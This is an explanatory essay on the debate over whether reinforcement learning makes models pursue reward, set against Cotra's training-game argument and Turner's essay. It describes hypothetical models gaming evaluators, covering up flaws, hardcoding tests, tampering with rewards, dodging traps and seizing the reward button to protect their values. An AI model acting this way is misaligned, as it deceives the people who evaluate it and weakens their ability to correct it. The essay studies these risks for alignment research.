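# Cotra's training-game objection to "Reward is not the optimization target"

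## How reinforcement learning uses reward

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI model by trial and error. The model acts, a scoring process assigns a number to its behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. That number is the reward. Companies use the method to turn language models into assistants and working agents, and researchers disagree about what it produces. Does a model trained on reward come to want reward? It might instead come to aim at the tasks that its developers were rewarding, or at something that merely went along with those tasks, or it might have nothing that deserves the name of a goal. ("Want" is shorthand for what a model's choices aim at. It takes no view on whether the model feels anything.)

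Two essays from July 2022 disagree about whether training makes a model pursue reward. On 18 July, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra argued that training pushes a capable model to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to its evaluators and knowingly disregarding their intent wherever that earns more reward. On 25 July, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, published *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argued that reward shapes how a model thinks but does not generally become the model's goal. Cotra's essay came first, so the objection is an application of its argument to Turner's thesis rather than a reply by Cotra. The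 two discussed it in the comments under Cotra's essay.

During training, it can be hard to tell whether a coding model aims to fix the bug or to get a high score. A model with either aim will fix the bug as long as fixing it earns the score. The two aims lead to different behavior when the scorer makes a mistake that the model can exploit, or when the model gets access to the score itself.

### Pretraining, then reinforcement learning

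A large language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, learning to predict each next token (a word or part of one). Pretraining uses no reward. The algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token more probable. The text covers nearly everything people write about, including machine learning, so a pretrained model usually has some concept of reward before it receives any.

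Cotra describes reinforcement learning for a hypothetical future model that does research at a computer. The model first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what a human would do at the keyboard, and then starts reinforcement learning. This stage runs in episodes, each a series of steps in which the model receives an observation, takes an action and sometimes gets a reward. The algorithm trains the model to increase its total reward through the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Rewards can come from a game engine's score or from people judging whether an answer was truthful. The model also earns more for writing software that runs fast and has a style reviewers like.

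A policy is the trained model, seen as a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The policy gives every possible action a probability, and training changes those probabilities.

### The policy-gradient update

Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient algorithms, a family that includes REINFORCE, the simplest member, and PPO, which developers have widely used on language models. In its basic form the update after one action is

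$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \times R \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ is the parameters, R is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose. The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability that the policy π gave to the action *a* it took in situation *s*. This gradient is the direction in which shifting the parameters makes that action more likely fastest. A larger reward means a larger step in that direction, and a negative reward reverses the step.

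Take a model with only two parameters, one raw score (a "logit") for each of two actions. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The model happens to take the first action and gets a reward of 1. For this kind of policy the gradient for the chosen action's logit is one minus its probability, here 0.5, and for the other logit it is minus the other action's probability, here −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, the first logit moves by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.2 and the second by −0.2. The new probability of the first action is

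$$\frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2}+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.60$$

A reward of 2 would have raised the probability of the first action to about 69%, a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 40%, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged. The update would have been the same even if the second action would have earned a reward of 10, because the model didn't try that action and the formula doesn't include rewards for actions the model didn't take.

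Most real systems subtract an estimate of the expected reward from the actual reward, so the parameters change much only when a result is better or worse than usual. PPO also limits how far one round of updates can shift the policy. The basic algorithm multiplies the reward for the whole episode by the gradient for every action in it, so a useless step in a successful episode becomes more likely along with the useful ones. Over many episodes, useless steps also occur in failures, so the updates for them tend to cancel out.

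### What the model does not need to know

In the worked example, the model picks an action and the training code then multiplies a gradient by 1, but the model never receives that number as input. Vladimir Mikulik (2019) made this point in *Utility ≠ Reward*, three years before Turner. He wrote that the policy makes each decision independently of the reward signal, which is normally used only to adjust the policy between actions. Sam Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, replaces the usual analogy of a dog that learns to sit for biscuits with one about selective breeding. A breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit on command, even though no dog has ever been given a biscuit.

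The formula shows that reward can shape a model that does not know reward exists. Ringer goes further and concludes that no model can learn the goal "get more reward", since the model does not see the reward. This does not follow, because a model can learn about its reward by routes other than the update, just as a student can work for a mark that the examiner has not yet written down. The model can learn about it from pretraining text, from a prompt that explains the grading, or from test files left in its working directory, and developers can also print the score in its input. Mikulik is more careful and leaves room for a policy with an accurate internal representation of the reward.

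The formula also doesn't include the model's motive. Suppose one model takes the first action because it likes the task and another takes it because it expects a good score. If both gave the action a probability of 50%, the update raises it to 60% in both. In a deep network, the gradient also runs back through the internal computations that fed into the choice, so the two models' parameters will change differently, and the computations that favoured the action will tend to grow stronger in each. But no term in the algorithm favours one motive over the other. Reward-directed thinking gains on task-directed thinking only if it leads to higher reward, or if it was already more common or easier to strengthen.

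Language models that reason in writing are a partial exception, because training can directly reinforce a motive they write down. The tokens in their reasoning are actions, so the update applies to them as well as to the final answer. Suppose a model writes that the grader runs only the three visible tests, decides to write code for those three, and gets full reward. The update raises the probability of both the code and the sentence about the grader. If the model had instead written that the user needs the program to handle empty files, and produced the same code, the update would have raised the probability of that sentence. Training reinforces an unwritten motive only through the computations that produce the model's output.

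### Three meanings of "optimization target"

The phrase in Turner's title can refer to at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim, that the training algorithm searches for policies that earn high reward, is close to true by definition. Averaged over the episodes that the current policy generates, the policy-gradient update points in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. The search is local and may never find the best policy. Mikulik distinguishes what a process has optimised a system *for* from what the system itself is optimising. Engineers have optimised bottle caps heavily, for example, but a bottle cap isn't optimising anything.

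Another claim is that the trained policy behaves as if it were aiming at reward, even when getting reward and doing the task require different actions. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" this way, as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent needs no explicit representation of reward, since a large enough collection of habits could produce the same choices.

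Mikulik imagines an agent that learns to find the exit in a series of mazes where the exit door is always red. Its developers then freeze the policy and put it in mazes with blue exits and red objects scattered about. The agent might still head for the exit, blunder into walls, or competently seek out the red objects, and the training reward would have been the same in each case. Ringer recounts a real example that Langosco and colleagues found in the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. This is good evidence that an algorithm can search for high reward and find a policy that does not pursue reward outside the training levels. It is weak evidence about language models, because the CoinRun agent had no way of learning what a reward was.

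The remaining claim is that the policy values reward for its own sake. This is the claim Turner denies most directly. He says that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. The claim is stronger than the behavioural one, because a model might pursue reward throughout training only because a high score protects some other goal from modification, and not care about reward once training ends. Turner's essay mixes the two, since its thesis is about what agents value and its definition is about what they choose.

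*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes the states that a learned policy leads an agent to pursue from the "success metric", which for a reinforcement learning agent is the output of the reward function. Optimization for the success metric is typically what leads the agent to pursue those states. This distinction clears up the confusion between algorithm and policy, but it leaves open whether a model could come to treat a high score as one of the states worth pursuing, which is where Cotra and Turner disagree.

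### Gaming, tampering and awareness

*Specification gaming* means scoring well through a solution that the designers did not intend, as when a coding model hardcodes the expected answers to a set of tests. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, give a formal account of the underlying problem, under the name "reward hacking". Developers usually cannot write down the reward they truly care about, so they train on a proxy. Write J for the expected total reward of a policy. The proxy is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, π and π′, such that

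$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

The definition describes a case where switching from π to π′ improves the score but makes the real result worse. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. The definition doesn't refer to the policy's aims, and the boat didn't need a concept of a score to behave this way.

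*Reward tampering* means changing the mechanism that computes or records the reward. A model that finds and edits the file holding its score is tampering, whereas the boat exploited the scoring system without changing it. Cotra lists such direct editing among the ways a deployed model might raise its reward. An older name for a closely related idea is "wireheading", after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through electrodes. The philosophy paper *Against Proxy* (2026) also distinguishes wireheading from reward hacking.

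A model has *situational awareness* if it knows that it is a model in training, how it is scored, and who scores it. Cotra treats this as a matter of degree. A dog that steals food only when nobody is looking has a little of it. A literature student who knows the professor's politics and how they affect the grading has much more. This knowledge is not itself a motive, so the student may still write an honest essay.

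A thing has *terminal value* for an agent that values it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* for an agent that values it as a means to something else. Most people value money instrumentally, for what it buys, but a miser values it terminally. A model could value reward in either way. A model that aims at reward during training, for whatever reason, is a *training-gamer*, and one that does so because reward is what it ultimately wants is a *reward-seeker*. A reward-seeker and a training-gamer that values reward only instrumentally may earn the same reward on the training tasks, and the policy-gradient update has no separate term for why a model aims at reward.

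## Turner's case that trained models do not seek reward

The policy-gradient update has no term for motive, so anyone who thinks that training makes a model want reward needs a further argument. Turner thinks the usual ones fail. *Reward is not the optimization target* defends two theses. The first is that deep reinforcement learning will not make agents value reward intrinsically and primarily. The second is that reward should be understood as something that changes the agent, although researchers often treat a reward function as a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for binning a piece of trash, the utility view implies that binned trash is worth 1. Turner says that the reward only changes the robot, making it better at recognising trash and more inclined to fetch it. He points to reward shaping, in which developers reward an agent for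 steps toward a goal even though they don't value those steps.

Turner claims only that trained agents will not "primarily" value reward. He expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values around reward, as many people do. But he denies that they will be reward optimizers, which reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. A reward optimizer would, for example, choose the reward of eating pizza without the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward. Turner admits in a footnote that most people who had to choose between the pleasure and the pizza would take the pleasure. This is in tension with his use of humans as evidence, though he adds that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

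### What reward strengthens

Turner imagines someone going out for pizza with friends. The first bite triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it will be fun to see my friends," "the pizza shop is nearby" and "there is a slice in front of me." Almost none of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had also been thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry," reward would strengthen that thought too, and the person might over time come to pursue reward for its own sake. But reward does not automatically produce such thoughts.

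He then describes a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at the time, so the button presses strengthen computations about trash and cans. If the robot later learns what the button does and considers pressing it, Turner sees no reason for it to do so, because its training has never strengthened the habit of choosing actions for the sake of button presses. He also responds to the objection that the robot could have thought early on that putting trash away leads to reward. If the room had blue walls, he answers, the robot could equally have thought that putting trash away leads to blue walls, and nobody expects it to end up caring about blue walls.

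Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied that the argument seemed to rule out too much. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to process the meaning of words, although it can't have done so at the start of training. That would be hard to explain if training found only what the network already represents. Turner answered that an agent in a maze has to tell exits from walls to act well, so training builds features for both. The agent has no comparable need to represent the memory register that stores its reward. This answer is reasonable for a maze with a perfect scorer, but weaker where the scorer makes predictable mistakes, because a model that represents the scorer can then get more reward.

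Turner later softened the essay on this point. It originally said that agents that don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimizers. It now says that the most direct way to become one is to already be making reward-motivated decisions.

### What the convergence theorems require

Reinforcement learning has theorems that guarantee, under certain conditions, that an algorithm will arrive at the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value V for every state and recalculates each entry over and over:

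$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. This version assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. A large reward in a distant state raises the estimates for the states next to it, then for their neighbours, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives on the fifth step is worth 100 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 at the start, so an agent choosing between it and an immediate reward of 10 would go for the 100. In Turner's example, the distant reward is cocaine on the other side of the world, and after enough recalculation the policy is to go and get it.

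People's brains do not force them to do this, and Turner thinks the reason carries over to AI. The guarantee depends on the algorithm covering every state and action. A real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action once, so it will leave most untried, quite possibly including taking control of its own reward. He later gave the example of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft. Suppose a glitch awarded a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions. The reward-maximizing policy would use the glitch, but training would never find it. Even with only two possible actions at each step, a random player would produce the sequence about once in 10⁹⁰ tries.

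Turner's argument refutes the claim that reinforcement learning must, as a matter of mathematics, produce a reward maximizer, but it is much weaker against the claim that it might well produce one. Christiano pointed out that reward and the intended task differ in ordinary training whenever the scorer is imperfect, even if the agent never discovers an exotic source of high reward. Limited exploration would teach an agent the task instead of reward only if the two matched exactly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. An agent that can plan or read may also know that an action yields high reward without ever having tried it.

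### Selection for reward

Turner accepts that training selects for policies that earn high reward, but he denies that the resulting policies must therefore want reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on genes, including through relatives), but it did not produce people whose aim in life is to maximize this. So the fact that a policy was selected for X does not by itself show that it wants X.

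He also explains why it may fail for AI. Imagine that an agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal and 0 otherwise, and that the goal is always the only red object around. For any policy π, then,

$$J(\pi) = P(\text{reaches the goal}) = P(\text{reaches a red object})$$

where J is the expected reward. A process that selects for reward selects exactly as hard for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. An agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that wants red objects, and something other than the score has to settle which of them training produces.

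In a later discussion, Turner added the example of a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not about biology. The gunsmith reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would be much fitter than wolves without them, and concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles. He is right about the advantage but overlooks that no series of mutations leads to sniper rifles. Turner thinks many arguments about what training "selects for" have the same gap, and that fixing them requires working out what the training process can reach.

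Christiano responded that if a model would score better, that is still a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find it, though not proof that it will. He also doubted the evolutionary example, since people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren, and further selection would strengthen it. Turner granted that this might be a good argument for expecting an outcome, but said it did not describe the chain of causes leading there. They therefore disagree partly about who has to supply the details. However, a rifle is a poor comparison for reward-seeking in a language model, because the model already has the concept of reward. The equation above also holds only while reward, goal and redness always occur together, and Cotra's argument is about training in which they don't.

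### Avoiding a change of goal

Turner's remaining argument concerns an agent that already cares about something other than reward. A robot that cares about clearing up trash, and understands its training, can foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button. Less trash would then get cleared up, so it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks this is why most people don't seek to stimulate their brains' reward systems directly. They care about things like their dogs, and don't want to stop caring about them. If a robot might press the button by accident early in training, he advises keeping it out of reach until the robot can predict the effect.

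Turner gave an example of this in his exchange with Christiano. An agent has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. A new maze contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent predicts that eating the blueberry would train it to want blueberries, and that it would then get fewer raspberries, so it never enters the maze. Because it never eats the blueberry, training never makes it want blueberries.

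Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, since an agent that can foresee how a reward will change it can presumably foresee the reward too. The commenter argued that EfficientZero, a game-playing algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, would go for the blueberry. Turner replied that he was only giving a sufficient condition for training to miss the highest reward, and that he couldn't say how often it would hold. The outcome depends largely on how the agent ranks its plans. EfficientZero ranks them by predicted reward, but an agent that ranks them by what it has learned to value might well stay out of the maze.

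Even if Turner is right here, his conclusion covers only reward as a terminal value. An agent that wants to keep its present goals has a motive to score well, so that training has little to correct. An agent that did this would be an instrumental training-gamer. *Reward is not the optimization target* quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, as saying that such an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. Pope correctly classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the distinction is not very reassuring.

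### Shard theory

In September 2022, Pope and Turner proposed the shard theory of human values, which suggests what trained agents might want if they don't primarily want reward. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it was reinforced. When a baby drinks juice, the taste of sugar triggers reward and strengthens whatever led to the drinking. The resulting "juice shard" makes the baby reach for juice when it sees a familiar bottle. Other shards draw it towards toys or adults, so it may go back and forth between a bottle and an interesting visitor. The juice shard steers the baby towards juice, as the baby understands it, and not towards the reward that juice produced.

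In the theory's metaphor, shards "bid" for plans. If remembering juice has tended to lead to plans that end with juice, the juice shard will come to prompt that memory. Some shards also become strategic. An adult's concern for health may steer them away from the sweet shop, so that the craving for sweets is never triggered or reinforced. Turner's claim about the button relies on the same process. The robot's concern for trash forms first and steers the robot away from experiences that would build up a competing shard. *Shard Theory*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, suggests that negotiation between sophisticated shards might also explain weakness of will.

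The theory's main example is humans, and that evidence is disputed. Christiano doubted that reinforcement learning alone could account for things like the fear of death. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that many human values are highly heritable, which he took to contradict the theory.

The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan published a detailed appraisal in December 2022. He sympathised with the project, but noted that it had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. He also argued that broad training weakens Turner's point about red objects. One maze may have dozens of features that always accompany reward. As developers add more kinds of task, fewer features accompany reward in all of them, and an agent that pursues an imperfect stand-in does worse than one that pursues some representation of reward directly. An agent trained on mazes, sonnets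 and tax returns can't succeed just by wanting red things. Turner's essay had anticipated this argument. It says that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-based thinking across many tasks, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only by its own task, but that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

In the comments, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected that programmers don't want reward hacking and will change the training setup if they see it. Chan answered that the programmers would need a second measure to judge the result, so they would be selecting for the sum of the two measures, which an agent could learn to pursue. Turner disagreed, arguing that if programmers use the second measure only to decide when to stop training, the algorithm never adjusts the model towards it, which is very different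 from rewarding the model for the sum. Another commenter said that agents definitely maximize reward on the tasks they were trained on. Turner answered that they often don't, since they die in video games and miss expert tricks.

Turner estimated a 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions primarily on the basis of something very close to reward, such as the number in the reward register, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake. These are rough personal guesses, but they suggest that he was disputing only the claim that reward would be the primary basis for agents' decisions.

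### Which algorithms the essay covers

In September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. The original text had suggested that the key lessons applied in general. Model-free methods learn directly which actions tend to do well, while model-based methods learn to predict what their actions will lead to and plan with those predictions.

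Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected that the note leaves out the agents that matter, because any highly capable agent will plan. Gwern also argued that the thesis fails even with the restriction, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that does its own model-based learning. In a game with two levers where only the left one gives a reward, REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs to choose left. If someone stops the training and swaps the levers, the network goes on choosing left forever. The same algorithm can train a recurrent network, which has a memory, on a game where the levers swap now and then, with the network's past rewards as input. Even with its parameters fixed, this network loses only a few times after a swap before it changes levers.

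In effect, it has learned to estimate whether a swap has happened. Say that the good lever pays half the time and the other never does, and that the chance of a swap just before a run of losses is 1 in 30. After *n* losses in a row, the odds that the levers have swapped are

$$\frac{1/30}{29/30} \times \frac{1}{(1/2)^n} = \frac{2^n}{29}$$

which passes even odds at the fifth loss. So a training algorithm that doesn't plan can produce a policy that follows the reward wherever it goes. That refutes any inference from the simplicity of the algorithm to the simplicity of what it trains. It does not give us a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the game contains no task apart from getting the reward, and so the network never has to choose between them.

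The two also argued about AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. It searches through possible moves and uses a trained network to estimate how promising each position is. Turner held that reward is not its target, since the search relies mostly on learned estimates, and said he would agree with gwern if the program relied mostly on searching on the reward signal directly. Gwern replied that the network is only a shortcut, because with enough search the program reaches the end of the game, where the true reward corrects any error in the estimates. Programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes a win more certain, because the reward depends only on who wins. Gwern's argument is the stronger one for a system whose designers built the reward into the search. A language model trained with PPO has no such component, and whether it learns something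 equivalent is an empirical question. Gwern expects that it can, because pretraining teaches it to imitate people, who plan.

### The revision of December 2025

Turner returned to the essay in December 2025 and withdrew one of its arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent has no concept of reward that early. That may be true of a robot trained from scratch. Language models, however, learn about reward in pretraining, so thoughts about it can occur from the first episode and reinforcement learning can strengthen them. Turner says he didn't understand this in 2022, when he was mostly picturing robots. The original essay mentioned pretraining but said he had not yet analysed it.

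This also affects arguments that Turner did not withdraw. The pizza and trash-robot examples depend on the learner not thinking about reward, but a language model may be thinking about it. The claim that an agent will protect its existing goals depends on those goals forming before any interest in reward, which is no longer a safe assumption. The point about selection still holds, because a pretrained model knows about trash, bugs and users as well as reward, and it can know about something without aiming at it.

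Turner gives three reasons for thinking reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Models now start with the concept of reward. They have also read a lot about smart AIs that always seek reward, and may act out that stereotype once they see themselves as smart AIs. Finally, models have turned out to be easier to steer than he expected, so a developer could probably make one prioritise reward by telling it to. This last reason is little evidence of what happens when no developer tries to do so, and Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimizer.

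Turner also denies that recent "reward hacking" has refuted him. Researchers have used that term both for raising the reward signal for its own sake and for finding unintended solutions, which is also called specification gaming. He says that they have seen almost entirely specification gaming in language models, and he cites an experiment in which a model almost never tampered with its reward. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", the phrase may be a loose way of referring to doing well, it may repeat how AIs talk in the pretraining text, or the model may be treating reward as a means to another end.

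Turner's distinction between specification gaming and wanting reward is fair, but it settles less than he suggests. Specification gaming is a behaviour, and wanting reward is a motive that could produce it. Turner says that nobody can yet reliably test why a model acted as it did, so a hardcoded test is weak evidence either way. His 2022 definition makes his case harder to defend, because it was about choices. A model that hardcodes the tests gets reward without completing the task, which meets half of the definition. To meet the other half, it would have to turn down the chance to complete the task for no reward, and coding tasks seldom offer that choice.

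In a separate post, Turner mentions an "update towards expecting reward-seeking", but still objects to the phrase "models get reward", regardless of what models turn out to aim at. He writes that current models don't experience a reward as an event they can remember within an episode.

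## Cotra's case that training favours models that pursue reward

Cotra's argument, unlike Turner's example of the goal and the red objects, concerns training in which honest work and reward-directed work earn different scores. She calls the hypothetical research model Alex and the fictional company that trains it Magma.

Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, even one that could defeat humanity. It uses the kind of reinforcement learning described earlier, which Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Cotra assumes without argument that this method can produce a model able to do research on its own. Magma makes only a naive effort at safety. If testers catch Alex deceiving someone, engineers add similar situations to the training data, penalise the deception and check on fresh examples that it has stopped. Cotra wants to know what would happen if nobody took special precautions,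 and she doesn't claim that companies will behave like this.

### From evaluators' errors to reward-directed behaviour

Cotra expects Alex to understand its own training very well. Magma wants Alex to do machine learning research, among other things, and this includes writing the code that calculates rewards for models much like Alex. Evaluators also have a reason to teach Alex that it is a model, since knowing this makes it a better assistant. Cotra thinks the fact that it is a model will be about as obvious to Alex as the fact that dropped objects fall.

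The people who score Alex make mistakes, and Alex can foresee many of them. Cotra says that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, it would have received more reward by hiding what it knew about the solar system than by reporting it. Modern evaluators presumably have blind spots too. They may be swayed by flattery, or notice that a supply chain runs efficiently from day to day but miss that a rare shortage would cripple it. In such cases, a model that works out what the evaluator will reward scores higher than one that does what the evaluator intended.

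Cotra says that training would "incentivize" Alex to play the training game. In a footnote, she explains that she means only that this behaviour would earn more reward than the alternatives. She also believes that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, would find the behaviour and keep it. She thinks it would be strange if gradient descent could produce a model that transforms science but could not find an obvious strategy that consistently scores better. She accepts that it may fall short of the best policy in many odd ways, but sees no reason to expect it to fall short in the way that would suit us.

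An invented example shows how little advantage the argument needs. Suppose Alex goes through 1,000 episodes, each with a top score of 1. In 950 of them the evaluator judges correctly, so honest work and reward-directed work both score 1. In the other 50 the evaluator makes an error that Alex can foresee, so honest work scores 0 and reward-directed work scores 1. The average scores are

$$\bar{R}_{\text{honest}} = \frac{950 \times 1 + 50 \times 0}{1000} = 0.95 \qquad \bar{R}_{\text{reward-directed}} = \frac{950 \times 1 + 50 \times 1}{1000} = 1.00$$

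If Magma fixes 40 of the errors, the honest strategy's average rises to 0.99. If it fixes all 50, the two strategies tie at 1.00. Cotra stresses that removing errors can let honesty match the training game but not beat it. She suspects that a model would still be more likely to play the training game if they tied, but she doesn't argue for this.

Magma could also set traps that look like evaluators' errors but penalise a model for exploiting them. Suppose that 25 of the 950 other episodes are traps, that falling for one scores −1, and that honest work in one scores 1. A model that exploits every apparent error now averages 0.95, no better than an honest model, and more traps would put it behind. But a model that aims at reward can adapt by exploiting an apparent error only when doing so raises its expected score, which with these scores requires a chance above two-thirds that the error is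 real. It would otherwise behave honestly, so the traps would improve its behaviour without changing its aim. Cotra also expects a capable model to find opportunities that it knows aren't traps, such as a security flaw that it can recognise only because it understands computer hardware better than Magma's engineers do.

### Different motives with the same score

A reward-seeker would score 1.00 in the example, and so would a model that wants to discover the secrets of the universe and expects a high score to lead Magma to build more models like it. A model with no overall goal could do equally well if it had picked up enough habits for pleasing evaluators, such as praising one reviewer's ideas and echoing another's politics. Turner's equation about red objects therefore also applies to the motives of models that all chase the score. The example gives a reason to expect training to move models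 away from straightforward honesty, but no reason to expect it to produce a reward-seeker rather than one of the others.

In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra gives a reason to expect training to favour pursuing reward over relying on habits. A habit works in situations like those in which the model learned it, but a model that works out how to maximise reward in the present episode can also cope with situations it has never met. This advantage grows as training becomes more varied. Some researchers hope that variety will instead favour honesty. If Alex faced evaluators with many different biases, the biases might cancel out, leaving honesty as the only policy that is always rewarded. Cotra grants that uncertainty about the evaluator would make Alex somewhat less manipulative, but she expects it to pick up clues about who is judging, and some tactics, like flattery, work on almost everyone.

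Turner's essay had answered a similar argument by saying that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. That reply fails where evaluators make predictable errors, because a model that simply does the activity scores lower than one that exploits those errors. However, Cotra's point shows only that training favours models that *think* about reward, which would include a model that needs a high score for some other purpose.

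### The exchange with Turner

In the comments under Cotra's essay, Turner asked why reinforcing the computations that led to, say, a person smiling would make a model value reward as an end, and strongly enough for reward to primarily determine its behaviour. Cotra answered that she was agnostic about that. She was making a "behavioral" claim that training would select the strategy of figuring out how to get the most reward over a strategy like always doing the nice thing. She described this as a filter that models with many different psychologies could pass through, and she thought people should reason about that whole range of models.

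Turner then asked where the selection comes from, and whether the designers would throw away an impressive AI because it failed to get reward on one occasion. He also pointed out that some neuroscientists know that stimulating the brain produces more reward, yet don't wirehead themselves. Cotra replied that she had meant selection by gradient descent, not by the designers.

That answers the question about selection, since each of the 50 episodes in the example would adjust Alex's parameters without anyone discarding a model. It doesn't address the neuroscientists, but they are a better analogy for reward tampering than for playing the training game, because hardly any of them try stimulating their own brains, whereas evaluators' errors come up in the ordinary course of work. A closer comparison would be how scientists respond to journals that prefer striking results. Cotra lists p-hacking,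 which means trying different analyses until one looks significant, among the ways people optimise for looking good. A scientist may do this out of ambition or habit without valuing a significant result for its own sake, so the comparison supports Cotra's claim about behaviour but doesn't bear on Turner's claim about ends.

A commenter called Not Relevant objected that by the time Alex understands its situation, it will already have learned habits that please people fairly reliably. These habits should keep working afterwards, so the pressure to replace them with a concern for reward seems very weak. In the example, habits that handled 45 of the 50 errors would average 0.995, leaving only 0.005 to gain. The commenter thought larger differences would come only from rare events, such as an operator's mistake.

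Cotra disagreed. She said that in basically every complex episode, a model could do a little better by thinking explicitly about reward and being slightly less than forthright, for instance by covering up small flaws in its work. Not Relevant found this "pretty convincing", but wondered whether training would change the model's whole objective or merely add reasoning about reward to its existing habits. Cotra expected a messy mixture of motives. She thought that when they conflicted, a drive towards reward, or towards something that depends on reward, would override a drive to be helpful, because it would lead to a high score more reliably.

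The strength of this pressure depends on how often dishonesty increases reward, which must vary with the type of work. Cotra says that demanding proofs would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where people can check them easily, but not in policy or economics. Her claim about basically every complex episode is therefore more plausible for writing a policy report than for proving a theorem.

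### Whether early habits last

Another objection to Cotra is that the order in which a model learns things matters. Early in training, Alex would be bad at deception, so evaluators would catch and penalise its attempts. It might then develop a lasting aversion to clever tricks, much as most children who learn not to steal grow into adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it.

Cotra replies that Alex might just as well develop some other early attachment that went along with doing well, such as curiosity or a dislike of sameness. She also doubts that an aversion to tricks would survive consistent rewards for deception. The policy-gradient formula suggests that it could survive for quite a while. Take a policy with two actions, as in the earlier worked example, and let *p* be the probability that it deceives when the evaluator is open to it. Apart from the learning rate, the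 average push on the logit for deceiving is

$$p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{deceive}} - R_{\text{honest}})$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the push is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.1%, because the model rarely tries deception and so is rarely rewarded for it. Still, the push is towards deception unless *p* is exactly zero. An early aversion to deception would slow the change, but whether it prevented the change would depend on how long training lasted.

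Cotra also replies that Alex, unlike a child, may already have learned about its situation and about reward in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. It might therefore "latch onto" maximising reward almost immediately. Turner accepted in 2025 that language models start with the concept of reward, though having the concept doesn't by itself make a model pursue reward.

Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, argued that gradient descent has to follow a nearly continuous path rather than jump to the model with the highest reward. Capabilities grow gradually along this path, which might favour benign models. A commenter called dsj answered that behaviour can change suddenly even if capabilities don't. A model that plans for reward could consider deception, judge that it wasn't skilled enough, and stay honest until it was. But dsj acknowledged that this scenario assumes the model is already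 trying to get reward, which is the point in dispute.

Some people Cotra had talked to thought that honesty might be simpler for a network than keeping one set of beliefs and presenting another. Cotra doubts that this would outweigh a substantial loss of reward, and notes that people do lie when enough depends on it, as undercover agents must. She attributes people's difficulty with lying to their evolutionary history, which a model doesn't share. Turner objected that evolution can't select directly for a trait like finding it hard to lie, so the difficulty must come from how people learn during their lives. Cotra said she hadn't meant to explain the mechanism, and only thought that people were weak evidence about AI because a very different process produces them.

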